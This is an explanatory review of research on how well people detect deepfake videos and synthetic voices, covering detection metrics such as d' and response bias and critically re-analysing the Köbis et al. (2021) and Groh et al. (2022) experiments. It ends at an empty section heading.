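# How well people detect deepfake videos and fabricated political speeches

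## What deepfakes are and how human detection is measured

A deepfake is a video or audio recording that a neural network has made or altered so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. The word first referred to face-swapped videos and now also covers forged voices and mouth movements. Making one once took specialist knowledge or expensive computers, but Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues reported in *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) that a consumer graphics card and off-the-shelf software were now enough.

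Detection models, which are trained to estimate the probability that a video is fake, can screen uploads in bulk, but people scrolling through a feed usually have only their eyes and ears to rely on. Three experiments have done much to shape what researchers know about how well people detect deepfakes this way. *Fooled twice* (Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021) measured how accurate viewers are and how accurate they think they are. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021; journal version 2022) compared individuals, crowds and a detection model. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people detect deepfakes of presidential speeches.

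### Kinds of fake and the traces they leave

A face swap puts one person's face on another person's body. The usual tool is an autoencoder, a network in which an encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short code and a decoder rebuilds a face from that code. The maker trains one encoder on both people and a separate decoder for each. The shared encoder learns what the two faces have in common, such as pose and lighting, and each decoder learns one person's features. The maker then runs a frame of person A through the encoder and person B's decoder, which produces B's face in A's pose. Software pastes that face into the original frame and blends the edges.

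Any of these steps can go wrong in a way a viewer might notice. If the pasted region stops at the brow, the old eyebrows can show beside the new ones. If the program aligns the face slightly differently from frame to frame, the face jitters. Dolhansky and colleagues also found that autoencoders had trouble with glasses and extreme head poses, and that some other methods produced uneven skin tone in dark scenes or eyes that wandered in different directions. A face swap usually keeps the original soundtrack, so listening more closely does not help viewers detect it.

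A lip-sync deepfake keeps the real speaker and changes only the mouth movements to fit a new soundtrack. *Hindi audio-video-Deepfake (HAV-DF)* (2024), which describes a collection of such videos, shows an example that looks nearly identical to the original, with subtle differences around the mouth. Viewers therefore have to look there for movements that seem unnatural or out of step with the words. The presidential deepfakes in the 2024 study by Groh and colleagues are of this type. The technique suits them because it works very well on someone who is already speaking and facing the camera.

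The new soundtrack can come from an actor who imitates the speaker or from a model that generates the voice from written text. To build a text-to-speech voice, the maker collects recordings of a person, converts them into a format that a network can process, and trains the network on the recordings and their transcripts, as Mai, Bray and colleagues explain in *Warning* (2023). The trained model can then read out sentences the person never spoke. This speech does not match the lips in existing footage, so *Vulnerability of Automatic Identity Recognition to Audio-Visual Deepfakes* (2023) does not use it in any of its fake videos. A lip-sync program can re-time the mouth movements to match the speech, but this adds a second place where traces of manipulation may appear.

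The cues that reveal a synthetic voice are harder to identify. Listeners in the experiment by Mai and colleagues mentioned pauses, intonation, pronunciation, speed and (mostly the English speakers) breathing. They mentioned the same cues whether their answers were right or wrong. An odd pause may well be a trace of synthesis, but odd pauses also occur in real speech.

Since about 2024, viewers have also seen scenes that a model generates entirely from a written prompt. These scenes have no join between a fake face and real footage, because everything in them is generated. The remaining traces are in motion that is not quite continuous, the edges of objects, and textures that change when they should not. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people silent clips of several kinds. Viewers recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still picture,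 but only 43% of those it had made from text alone. The gap is large, but the exact figures are uncertain because there were only six clips of each kind. Many generated scenes are not, strictly speaking, deepfakes. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, used everyday health, nature and entertainment scenes from the generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney. They asked whether AI or a human had made each video, which is a slightly different question from whether a given person really said something.

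### The DeepFake Detection Challenge dataset

The 2021 studies by Köbis and colleagues and by Groh and colleagues both used videos from a collection that Facebook's AI researchers built for a public contest between detection models. The researchers paid 3,426 people to speak on camera for roughly fifteen minutes each, indoors and outdoors, without professional lighting or make-up. All of them agreed to have their faces manipulated. Because time and computing power ran short, only 960 of them appear in the finished set. It contains 23,654 original clips and 104,500 deepfakes made from them, each ten seconds long.

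Most of the fakes are autoencoder face swaps. The researchers paired people of similar appearance because swaps between them tended to look better, but they also included some less realistic methods to represent low-effort fakes. They altered about four in five of the test clips, for instance by blurring, darkening or rotating them, or by laying text and shapes over the picture. Quality therefore varies widely within the set, and a study's accuracy figure depends a good deal on which clips it used.

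The team replaced the voice in some clips, whether or not the face was fake. They did not count a replaced voice as a deepfake, so a clip labelled "real" could in principle have an artificial voice.

The speakers in these clips are unknown actors who say uncontroversial things in nondescript places. Groh and colleagues see this as a way to isolate vision, because viewers cannot reason that a certain politician would never say such a thing or recall having seen the fake debunked. The clips also lack most of the cues people rely on outside the laboratory, such as who posted a video and what others said about it, so the scores measure how well people detect fakes by looking at faces.

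### Why accuracy is not enough

In the most common test, participants watch one video at a time and judge whether it is real or fake. Accuracy is the share of all items, real and fake, that a person classifies correctly. When half the items are fake, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and so does answering "real" every time, which detects none of the fakes.

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, measures a viewer's ability to tell fake videos from real ones separately from any tendency to favour one answer. Its two measures, sensitivity and response bias, assume that every video gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, and that these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for real videos and one for fakes. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. When d' is zero, the curves coincide and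 the viewer cannot tell fakes from real videos. The viewer answers "fake" whenever the impression passes a cutoff, and response bias, written c, is the position of that cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the viewer needs a stronger impression of fakeness than the midpoint to answer "fake", and so leans towards "real".

With "fake" as the signal, the two chances that matter are

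P("fake" when the video is fake) = Φ(d'/2 − c)

P("fake" when the video is real) = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Researchers observe the two rates and work backwards. If H is the rate for fakes (hits), F the rate for real videos (false alarms), and z the inverse of Φ, then d' = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

A hypothetical viewer judges 100 fakes and 100 real videos, and labels 50 of the fakes and 16 of the real videos "fake". Since z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.16) is about −1, the viewer's sensitivity (d') is about 1 and their cutoff (c) is about 0.5. The table compares this viewer with two others who have the same sensitivity but different cutoffs.

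| Invented viewer | Fakes called "fake" | Real videos called "fake" | Accuracy | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards "real" | 50 of 100 | 16 of 100 | 67% | 1 | 0.5 |
| No leaning | 69 of 100 | 31 of 100 | 69% | 1 | 0 |
| Leans towards "fake" | 84 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 67% | 1 | −0.5 |

Two viewers can have the same overall accuracy even if one accepts half of all fakes as genuine and the other rejects half of all genuine footage. Measuring accuracy on fakes alone would also be misleading, because the suspicious viewer would seem much better at detection than the trusting one, even though both distinguish fakes from genuine footage equally well.

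The person who always answers "real" breaks the formulas, because z(0) is minus infinity. The usual repair adds half an answer to each count of "fake" responses and one to each total. Xue and colleagues apply such a correction. On 100 videos of each kind it gives this person a d' of 0 and a c of about 2.6, which describes the behaviour well: no discrimination, and an overwhelming lean towards "real". (Papers differ in which class they treat as the signal. Swapping the classes leaves d' unchanged and reverses the sign of c.)

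The base rate, the share of items that are fake, matters just as much. Tests usually set it near 50%, partly for convenience, but Dolhansky and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in a million videos in realistic streams may be deepfakes. Even at a much higher rate of 10 fakes in 10,000 videos, the viewer who leans towards "real" would catch 5 fakes and wrongly flag about 1,600 genuine videos, so a video this viewer calls fake would almost certainly be real. The viewer's accuracy would be 84%, compared with 99.9% for someone who never flags anything.

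This also makes a tendency to answer "real" more reasonable than it looks in a laboratory. It is the sensible default in daily life, and people may bring it into a test where half the items are fake.

### Choosing from a pair

A test can instead show a fake next to the genuine recording and ask which is which. The viewer only has to decide which seems more fake, without needing a cutoff. A general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" doesn't affect the result, because each pair contains one of each. In the standard theory, an unbiased viewer gets Φ(d'/2) right when judging single items and Φ(d'/√2) right when choosing from pairs. The same viewer, with a d' of 1, would therefore score 69% on single items and 76% on pairs.

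Mai and colleagues tested both formats on the same set of voices, randomly assigning 529 people either to judge single clips or to pick the synthetic one from two recordings of the same sentence. Accuracy was 70% for single clips and 86% for pairs. The pooled single-clip answers imply a d' of about 1.07, from which signal detection theory predicts only 78% for pairs. The extra gain probably comes from hearing the same sentence twice, which lets listeners attribute any difference to the voice. With a single clip, they have to guess how the speaker normally sounds. Almost nobody has the genuine version for comparison outside a test, so results from pairs are best read as an upper bound on how well people do unaided.

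The scoring method can also affect results. Some studies weight each answer by the person's stated confidence, so that being 80% sure earns 0.8 when right and 0.2 when wrong. Mai and colleagues scored their single-clip test this way. Even for listeners who had first heard examples of synthetic speech, their model estimated a weighted score of about 52% for a clip of average length. The gap between that score and an unweighted accuracy of 70% in another study would mostly reflect the scoring method rather than a difference in skill.

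### Three forms of overconfidence

People can overrate their own ability in more than one way. Suppose someone judges 20 videos and gets 12 right, or 60%, which puts her in the middle of her group. If she thinks she got 15 right, she overrates her score, which psychologists call overestimation. If she thinks she did better than 70% of the others, she overrates her rank, which is called overplacement. If she was on average 80% sure of each answer when only 60% were correct, she was too sure of individual answers, which is called overprecision.

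People who overestimate their own scores don't necessarily overrate themselves relative to others. Xue and colleagues cite work by Moore and Healy in which people taking hard quizzes overestimated their scores but ranked themselves too low, while people taking easy quizzes did the opposite. In their own test of 973 American adults, Xue and colleagues found almost no overestimation on average. Participants expected to classify 62% of the videos correctly, and they did. Their average certainty also closely matched their accuracy. Their only clear error was ranking themselves about 13 percentile points too high.

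Each of those results depends on how the question was asked. The researchers asked participants to rank themselves among American adults but compared the answer with their rank within the study. If the volunteers were better than the public at spotting AI videos, some of the apparent overplacement was justified. Participants rated their certainty from 0% to 100%, although a pure guess between two answers already has a 50% chance of being right. Anyone who used a low number to mean "no idea" lowered the average and may have hidden some overprecision. A scale that starts at 50% avoids that problem, but people who are guessing can then err only by overstating their certainty.

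## Low accuracy and overconfidence: Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra, 2021

Köbis and colleagues tested whether people can tell deepfakes from genuine videos, whether trying harder helps, and whether people know how good they are at it. They recruited 210 participants, most of them British, through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant received £2.50 and watched 16 clips of about ten seconds, replaying them as often as they liked. After every clip, they said whether it was a deepfake, rated how sure they were, and answered a simple question about what the clip showed. Participants got 94% of the content questions right, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their mistakes about deepfakes.

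The researchers drew 16 clips at random from 3,000 DeepFake Detection Challenge videos that an MIT project had selected because they were especially hard for detection models to classify. Each clip had a genuine and a manipulated version. Some participants saw the manipulated version of eight clips and the genuine version of the other eight, while the rest saw the reverse. Comparing the answers to the two versions of a clip therefore shows how much the manipulation changed people's judgements. The researchers told participants that each video had a 50% chance of being fake and required them to pass a short quiz on the instructions before starting.

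### Accuracy, clip by clip

Participants classified 57.6% of the clips correctly, or about 9.2 out of 16, compared with the 8 expected from guessing. With 210 participants, this difference from chance is highly statistically significant. But accuracy was significantly above 50% on only 5 of the 16 clips when each was analyzed separately.

The published figures for each clip show where the ability came from. On the four easiest clips, participants called the manipulated version "fake" 67% of the time and the original only 19% of the time. On the other twelve they called the manipulated version "fake" 31% of the time and the original 27% of the time, which is hardly any discrimination at all. (A single clip needed an accuracy of roughly 57% to pass the significance test, so a few of those twelve may have been slightly detectable.)

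The title's claim that people "cannot detect deepfakes" is fair for twelve of the 16 clips but wrong for the other four. The abstract's milder claim, that people cannot *reliably* detect them, fits the results better. The overall score also depends heavily on which clips were chosen. If eight of the 16 had been as easy as the easiest four, the same people would have scored about 63%. The pool contained only videos that had been difficult for detection models, so it was not a representative sample of the deepfakes people might encounter.

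Still, 57.6% is close to what other researchers have found. In *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024) pooled 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives an average of 57.3% for video, with an interval from 47.8% to 66.6%, and describes this as chance level because the interval includes 50%. Köbis and colleagues had almost the same average and called it better than chance. Both statements can be right, because the average across studies is uncertain when their materials differ so much, and this uncertainty doesn't show that people in any given study were guessing. In a newer meta-analysis that covers only still pictures of faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found an average of 56.1% across 51 experiments and concluded that people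 do perform above chance.

### Warnings, money and lists of tips

Köbis and colleagues also tried to raise accuracy by motivating participants, whom they randomly assigned to three groups. A control group of 74 received only the instructions. Another 64 read a text by the legal scholars Chesney and Citron about the harm deepfakes can do. The remaining 72 could win £3 if their answer to one randomly chosen clip was correct. The groups averaged 9.1, 9.3 and 9.2 correct answers, differences well within what chance would produce.

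Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra concluded that people lack the ability to detect deepfakes, rather than the motivation. Their evidence supports only part of this. The control group rated its own motivation at 6.2 on average on a seven-point scale, and the other two groups gave nearly identical ratings. Since neither the warning nor the money made people feel more motivated, comparing the groups cannot show what extra motivation would achieve. The researchers acknowledge a possible ceiling effect, since participants who were already trying hard had little room to try harder. The experiment does show that people who say they are making an effort still do badly, but it doesn't show whether bored people scrolling through a feed would do worse.

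The bonus was also modest, since one more correct answer raised a participant's chance of winning by one in 16, worth about 19 pence. With groups of this size, the researchers could expect to detect only a difference of at least about one clip in 16, so they might have missed a smaller benefit.

Neither the text nor the bonus gave participants any idea what to look for. Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, tested whether such guidance would help. They showed 454 volunteers 20 clips from the same dataset, half of them fake, and gave one group a list of ten tips, such as checking whether the skin looks too smooth or whether facial hair looks natural. That group scored 61% and the control group 60%. The list didn't make people more confident either.

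The tips may have failed for a few reasons. Some volunteers had posted detection tips in the comments under the study's advertisements, so part of the control group may have read similar advice. Somoray and Miller also suggest that motivated viewers already examine faces closely, and that tips might work only together with practice and feedback. *As good as chance* lends some support to the last idea, since its pooled average rises to 65% for methods such as training with feedback, help from AI, and exaggerating the visible flaws in a fake. However, that average combines quite different kinds of help, and a 2025 review by Somoray, Miller and Holmes, *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, describes the results of such interventions as mixed.

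General warnings have not helped in later studies either. In *Deepfakes*, a thesis from the London School of Economics, content warnings did not improve accuracy, which was about 60%. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment in which 21.6% of participants picked out the one deepfake among five videos, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

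### The leaning towards "real"

Although Köbis and colleagues had told participants that half the clips were fake, they answered "authentic" 67.4% of the time. Fourteen people gave that answer to every clip. Together with the overall accuracy, this figure is enough to work out how people did on each kind of video. Let x be the share of real clips they identified and y the share of fakes. Since there were equal numbers of both,

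(x + y)/2 = 0.576

(x + 1 − y)/2 = 0.674

Adding the two equations gives x + 0.5 = 1.25, so x is 0.75 and y is about 0.40. This means participants recognised 75% of the genuine clips but only about 40% of the fakes. Köbis and colleagues confirm this in their supplement, which reports that participants called 40.2% of the fakes and 24.9% of the real clips "fake".

The reported sensitivity (d') of 0.484 and response bias (c) of 0.518 lead to nearly the same place. With the formulas from the previous section,

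P("fake" when the video is fake) = Φ(0.242 − 0.518) = Φ(−0.276) ≈ 0.39

P("fake" when the video is real) = Φ(−0.242 − 0.518) = Φ(−0.760) ≈ 0.22

The match is not exact because the researchers calculated d' and c for each person, from only 16 answers, and then averaged them. With the same d' and no leaning, accuracy would be Φ(0.242), or 59.6%, so the leaning lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points. Participants made so many mistakes because their sensitivity was low. The leaning mostly affected which mistakes they made, leading them to accept fakes rather than reject genuine clips.

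*As good as chance* claims that people have a 39% chance of detecting a deepfake, "which is worse than chance". Köbis and colleagues found a similar detection rate of 40%, but their participants called fakes "fake" more often than they called real clips "fake". They therefore had some ability to tell the two apart, but a tendency to answer "real" lowered their detection rate for fakes. The pooled 39% may well have a similar explanation.

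Participants tended to judge clips authentic even after learning that half were fake. Köbis and colleagues consider whether participants carried over the everyday base rate of fakes, but doubt that they did so deliberately, because everyone had passed the quiz on the 50% rate. They favor the explanation that people have a "seeing-is-believing" habit of accepting a video unless they find clear evidence against it.

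The confidence ratings in the supplement fit that account reasonably well. Participants who answered "authentic" were about 80% sure when they were right and 79% sure when they were wrong. Those who answered "fake" were 76% sure when right and 71% sure when wrong. This is roughly what one would expect if viewers answer "fake" when they have spotted something and "authentic" when they haven't, since failing to notice a flaw feels the same whether or not there is one.

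Not every study finds this leaning. Somoray and Miller expected it, but their volunteers answered "real" 51% of the time. They suspect that unpaid participants who hope to see their score rely less on mental shortcuts than paid participants do. That is plausible but untested, and the clips also differed. In a 2026 experiment by Xue and colleagues with silent, everyday scenes, participants correctly identified 63.5% of the human-made videos and 61.5% of the AI-generated ones, and the average c was 0.02.

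Sarfraz and colleagues report the opposite leaning, towards assuming that videos are synthetic, but their own totals contradict this. Viewers called 36% of the real clips "AI-generated". For the AI clips, the rates were 79% for animated stills, 43% for clips made from text and 49% for real footage that a model had extended beyond the edges of the frame, an average of 57%. With equal numbers of real and AI clips, slightly under half of all answers (about 47%) were "AI-generated". Among the real clips, only footage of natural scenery drew more wrong answers than right ones, with an accuracy of about 48%. Viewers called text-made clips "AI-generated" only a little more often than real ones (43% against 36%).

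Two other recent tests do show a leaning towards "real". In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026), Prolific participants judged 240 groups of four videos from two collections in which the picture, the sound or both might be fake. Three quarters of the videos were manipulated, but participants still answered "real" for 55% of the manipulated videos from one collection and 37% from the other. OwnYourAI's *Beyond the Naked Eye*, a company's summary of a 2026 experiment by Fatima, Wu and Uzun with 490 Americans, reports 76% accuracy on authentic videos and 59% on manipulated ones.

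| Test | Videos | Real videos identified | Fakes identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Köbis and colleagues | Challenge dataset, hard for detection models | 75% | 40% |
| Somoray and Miller | Challenge dataset, hard for people | about 61% | about 60% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues | Film, history and nature scenes | 64% | 57% |
| Xue and colleagues | Everyday scenes | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Soprano and colleagues, AV-Deepfake1M | Fake picture, sound or both | 77.5% | 45% |
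| Soprano and colleagues, Trusted Media Challenge | Fake picture, sound or both | 77.5% | 63% |
| OwnYourAI, on Fatima and colleagues | Manipulated videos | 76% | 59% |

The table is not reliable evidence that people have got better or that generators have failed to improve, because none of the later tests repeats the 2021 experiment with only the generator changed. Somoray and Miller came closest, but they recruited unpaid volunteers through Reddit and Facebook and excluded clips with uneven lighting or more than one person. Xue and colleagues chose their videos after a pilot test, partly by how difficult viewers had found them, so their accuracy figure partly reflects that choice. Sarfraz and colleagues had designers pick the best-looking results and did not tell viewers how many clips were fake. The tendency to answer "real" seems to appear more often with altered recordings of people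 than with wholly generated scenes, though the Somoray and Miller result is an exception.

### How overconfident were they?

The 2021 paper's claim, in its title, that people "think they can" detect deepfakes rests on two measurements that gave very different results. After each clip, participants rated their certainty on a slider from 50 (a coin flip) to 100. Their average certainty was about 78%, about 20 points above their accuracy. Certainty varied little between clips, from 74% to 83%, while accuracy ranged from 47% to 78%. The two were fairly close on the three easiest clips, but participants seem to have had little idea that they were guessing on the hardest ones.

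The slider probably exaggerates overconfidence, because people who are guessing can only err upwards on a scale that starts at 50. The midpoint is 75, so people who tend to avoid extremes will end up near the average that Köbis and colleagues found. Somoray and Miller, who used the same range and got an average of 74%, mention this as a possible explanation for their own result.

For the other measurement, at the end, participants estimated how many of the 16 clips they had classified correctly, and earned 50 pence if they were within one of the true number. On average they guessed slightly too high. The test statistic, t = 2.62 for 210 people, corresponds to a standardised difference of about 0.18 (2.62 divided by the square root of 210), which researchers usually call small. Based on the published spread of scores and the correlation discussed below, the average overestimate was no more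 than about 0.7 of a clip, provided that people with higher scores did not tend to make lower guesses. Taken literally, the ratings for individual clips would mean that participants expected to get 12.4 right, but when they estimated the total, with money at stake, the average was between 9.2 and 9.9.

So the same people look badly overconfident or only slightly so, depending on the question. A total may be easier to judge because participants knew that guessing would give them about 8. Their estimate of the total is also a more direct test of whether people overrate their ability, and by that measure they do, but only modestly.

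Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra also report that the worst performers were the most overconfident, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. They defined overconfidence as the number of correct answers a person estimated minus the actual number, and found a correlation of −0.475 between overconfidence and the actual number. Part of this is arithmetic, because the actual number is part of both measures. If everyone guessed 10, a person who scored 6 would be overconfident by 4 and a person who scored 13 would be underconfident by 3. The correlation would be −1, even though neither person had more insight than the other.

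Participants' scores varied about as much as they would have by luck alone. The standard deviation was about 1.9 clips, and it would have been about 2.0 if every participant had had the same 57.6% chance of being right on every clip. Many of the "worst performers" may therefore have been unlucky rather than less skilled, and they could hardly have known it. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is often "partially mechanical". With so little sign of stable differences in skill, the correlation they found may well be entirely mechanical.

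Later results on overconfidence are similarly mixed. Somoray and Miller's volunteers got about 12 of 20 clips right but thought they had got about 10, so they underestimated their total even though they were too sure of individual answers. More confident people were also slightly more accurate, and the researchers found no Dunning-Kruger pattern. Plohl, Smrke and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Deception*, cite this study alongside the 2021 one as evidence that people overestimate their performance, but Somoray and Miller's volunteers did so only on individual clips.

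In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, average estimates matched average scores, but the lowest-scoring quarter of participants expected to get 59% right and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Sorting people by score produces some of this gap automatically, as in the 2021 study, but here the scores varied more than luck alone would explain, so some of the gap may be real. Xue and colleagues also cite Fatima and colleagues, who found that 22.4% of their participants were overconfident and 27.6% underconfident. Two such groups can offset each other and leave an average near zero.

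Köbis and colleagues did not ask participants to rank themselves, so their study is not evidence for or against the overplacement in the 2026 experiment. Surveys that measure only confidence are even less informative. Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans* reports that 71% of 1,000 adults had at least some confidence in recognising AI-generated videos in November 2025. That figure includes 26% who were only "somewhat confident", which may be about right for people who identify six videos in ten correctly.

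Being too sure about a single video could matter more in practice than misjudging one's total score. Xue and colleagues found that participants who were too sure of their answers were more willing to share videos they thought were human-made and less willing to share those they thought were AI-generated. But for each video, participants judged its origin, rated their certainty and said how willing they were to share it, one after another, so the link may partly reflect how the researchers asked the questions.

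## Individuals, crowds and a detection model compared: Groh and colleagues, 2022

Köbis and colleagues compared their participants only with chance, but Groh and colleagues also compared theirs with the averaged judgement of many viewers and with the detection model that won the contest for which Facebook had built the dataset. They ran two experiments on a public website, Detect Fakes, which nearly all of the 15,016 participants found on their own.

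### Choosing the fake from a pair

In the first experiment, 5,524 visitors saw a deepfake beside the genuine clip it was made from, picked the one they thought was fake, and then learned the answer. The 56 pairs came from the same pool of difficult videos that Köbis and colleagues sampled. To build that pool, Groh's team trained their own detection model and kept the 3,000 fakes that it most confidently classified as real. They then drew 56 at random, leaving out any with an obvious fast flicker.

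For half of the video pairs, more than 83% of visitors chose correctly, and there were only three pairs for which fewer than half did. Among the 882 people who judged at least ten pairs, 82% scored above 65%, the accuracy of the contest-winning model.

This comparison makes the visitors look better relative to the model than they were. The model scored 65% on different videos, which it classified one at a time, and pairs are easier. Under standard signal detection theory, an unbiased judge who gets 65% of single clips right has a d' of 0.77 and would get Φ(0.77/√2), or about 71%, of pairs right. The visitors had also chosen to take part, and those who stayed for ten pairs were presumably more interested than most.

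### The contest winner and the single-video test

The winning model beat 2,115 other entries. It samples still frames from a video, and one neural network finds the face in each frame. A second, an image-recognition network, converts the face into numerical features, from which the model estimates the probability that the video is fake. During training, its maker randomly altered the images and blanked out patches of them, which makes a model less likely to rely on a single part of the image. Because the model works from still frames, it cannot use the soundtrack or measure movement directly.

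The second experiment tested people and this model on the same videos. The researchers drew 50 clips at random from the contest's final test set of 4,000, half of them fake, and added four clips of Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un. They recruited 304 Americans through Prolific, matched to the national population by age, sex and ethnicity, and another 9,188 people visited the website without being recruited. Participants watched one clip at a time and rated it on a slider from completely certain it was a deepfake to completely certain it was not.

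The recruits were right 66% of the time and the visitors 69%, or 72% for visitors who watched at least ten clips. The model was right on 40 of the 50 clips, or 80%. Only 13% of recruits beat it, and 27% of the visitors who watched ten or more. (The figure was 37% for visitors who watched fewer, but it is easier to get a short run right by luck.)

On the full set of 4,000 videos, however, the same model scored 65%. If that was its true accuracy, it would get 40 or more out of 50 random clips right only about 2% of the time, so these 50 were an unusually favourable sample. The average recruit matched the model's score on the full set but was well behind its score on these 50 clips, so the abstract's description of people and model as "similarly accurate" depends on which score one uses. Using the lower score would not be fair either, because clips that suited the model may also have been easy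 for people. A flickering face, for instance, raised the recruits' accuracy by 24 percentage points and the model's by 17.

Groh and colleagues counted a probability of exactly 50% as a failure. In the published results for each clip, the model gave that probability for seven of the ten clips it failed on. It rated the wrong answer as more likely on only the other three.

### What averaging can and cannot do

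The crowd mean is the average of everyone's slider position for a clip, treated as one judgement. It was right on 76% of the clips for the recruits, 80% for the visitors, and 86% for visitors who watched at least ten clips. The visitors' 80% equalled the model's accuracy. Each clip counts for two percentage points, so the recruits' and visitors' results differ by only two clips.

Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, but a larger crowd is more accurate only on clips that most people judge correctly. Suppose that each viewer independently has a 60% chance of judging a clip correctly. A majority of 11 viewers would then be right 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If a more deceptive clip lowers each viewer's chance to 40%, the majority of 11 would be right 25% of the time and the majority of 101 only 2%.

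The errors in the second experiment fit this well. The recruits' crowd mean was wrong on 12 clips, ten of which were fakes, and the visitors' crowd mean was wrong on ten, all of them fakes.

Many of those averages lay just on the "real" side of the midpoint, so the crowd ranked the clips better than its accuracy suggests. The area under the curve measures this ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real clip, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The model scored 0.957 and the recruits' crowd mean 0.936. Going by the published averages, calling a clip fake whenever the recruits' average suspicion passed about 38% would have made the crowd mean right on 44 of the 50 clips instead of 38. That cutoff was chosen using the correct answers, so it would probably do less well on new clips, but the improvement suggests that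 much of the crowd's error came from a shared leaning towards "real".

Later work has found that combining people's judgements can make detection better or worse. When Mai and colleagues averaged listeners' answers about synthetic voices, the area under the curve rose from about 0.74 for individual answers to 0.96. Soprano and colleagues collected ten judgements for each of their videos. Compared with individual judgements, majority voting raised the miss rate for manipulated videos from 55% to 72% in one collection and from 37% to 44% in the other, partly because ties counted as "authentic". It also lowered the share of genuine videos wrongly judged fake from 22.5% to about 8%.

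Soprano and colleagues also tried giving more weight to people who had done well on other videos. Misses fell to 64% and 33%, but false alarms rose to 25% and 17%, and the overall change in accuracy was not statistically significant. Weighting can do little when nearly everyone accepts a fake as real. Even people who noticed a problem often misidentified which part of the video was forged. In one collection, viewers who flagged a video with a forged soundtrack and a genuine picture blamed the picture alone 72% of the time.

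### Advice from the model

After each answer in the second experiment, participants saw the model's estimate and could move the slider again, which they did in 24% of cases. The recruits' accuracy rose from 66% to 73%, but stayed below the 80% they would have reached by copying the model. According to the abstract, people with access to the model are more accurate than either people or the model alone. This holds for the crowd mean, which ranked clips better after the advice than it had before, and better than the model did.

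No comparison group got a second look without advice. But participants typically spent only three seconds on the revision, so reconsidering the clip probably contributed little to the changes in their answers.

The benefit depended on whether the model's prediction was right. On the 40 clips where it was, people's accuracy rose by 10.4 points on average. On the ten where it was wrong or inconclusive, their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The loss was small partly because most of those ten predictions were inconclusive and none of the wrong ones had very high confidence.

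The model wrongly rated the deepfakes of Kim Jong-un and Vladimir Putin as very likely real, giving the Kim video a 2% chance of being fake and the Putin video 8%. After participants saw these estimates, the share who correctly identified the Kim video as fake fell from 56% to 34%, and the share for the Putin video fell from 70% to 55%. Groh and colleagues suggest that the model failed because it was trained on face swaps, whereas these were lip-sync deepfakes. Unlike the model, participants could also consider whether Putin or Kim would speak English or say such a thing.

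A rough calculation shows how much the size of the errors matters. Let p be the share of clips on which the model is right, and L the average loss in accuracy when it isn't. Advice helps overall if

10.4p > L(1 − p), or p > L/(10.4 + L)

The model needs to be right only about 21% of the time with the mild loss of 2.7 points, but about 64% of the time with the average loss of 18.5 points on the two political fakes. These figures are only an illustration, since the second loss comes from two videos and people would presumably stop trusting a model that was often wrong. The contest winner's accuracy on the full test set was almost exactly 64%, so its advice would have been nearly worthless if all its errors there had been confident ones.

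### Faces upside down, split and covered

People recognise faces largely as wholes, and turning a face upside down disrupts this more than it does the recognition of most other objects. If viewers use the same ability to spot deepfakes, disrupting it should lower their accuracy. Groh and colleagues therefore showed half of the clips in the second experiment in a distorted form, chosen at random: upside down, with the top and bottom halves of the face out of line, or with a black bar over the eyes.

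The recruits' confidence-weighted scores fell by about 4 points when the clip was upside down or the eyes were covered, and by about 6 when the face was split. Their score without these distortions was 65.5%, or 15.5 points above guessing, so the distortions removed between a quarter and two fifths of their advantage over chance. The visitors' scores fell by 4 to 7 points. In the first experiment, people had scored 5.6 points lower on upside-down pairs.

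Covering the eyes may also hide a flaw in the fake, such as a doubled eyebrow, so a drop in accuracy does not necessarily mean that people have a special way of seeing faces. Turning the clip upside down is a cleaner test because everything remains visible. The recruits labelled about 60% of fakes "fake" whether the clip was upright or upside down, but the share of real clips they wrongly labelled "fake" rose from 25% to 36% when the clips were inverted. They were more inclined to call an inverted clip fake, and also worse at telling fakes from real clips, with d' falling from about 0.92 to 0.62.

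The model scored 12 points lower on upside-down clips and showed no measurable drop on the others. A program can fail on upside-down faces because its training data included few of them, so the drop doesn't show that the model processes faces as people do. Its steady score on split faces isn't necessarily a strength either, since the researchers suggest that it may have learned details peculiar to its training videos.

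Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024) gave the same two tests to Berlin police officers and to "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to identify faces, and found no relationship between that ability and how well people detected deepfakes. This result is compatible with the evidence that seeing faces as wholes helps with detection. Ordinary face perception may be enough to notice that a face looks wrong, while remembering whose face it is depends on other abilities.

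### Why viewers did better than in 2021

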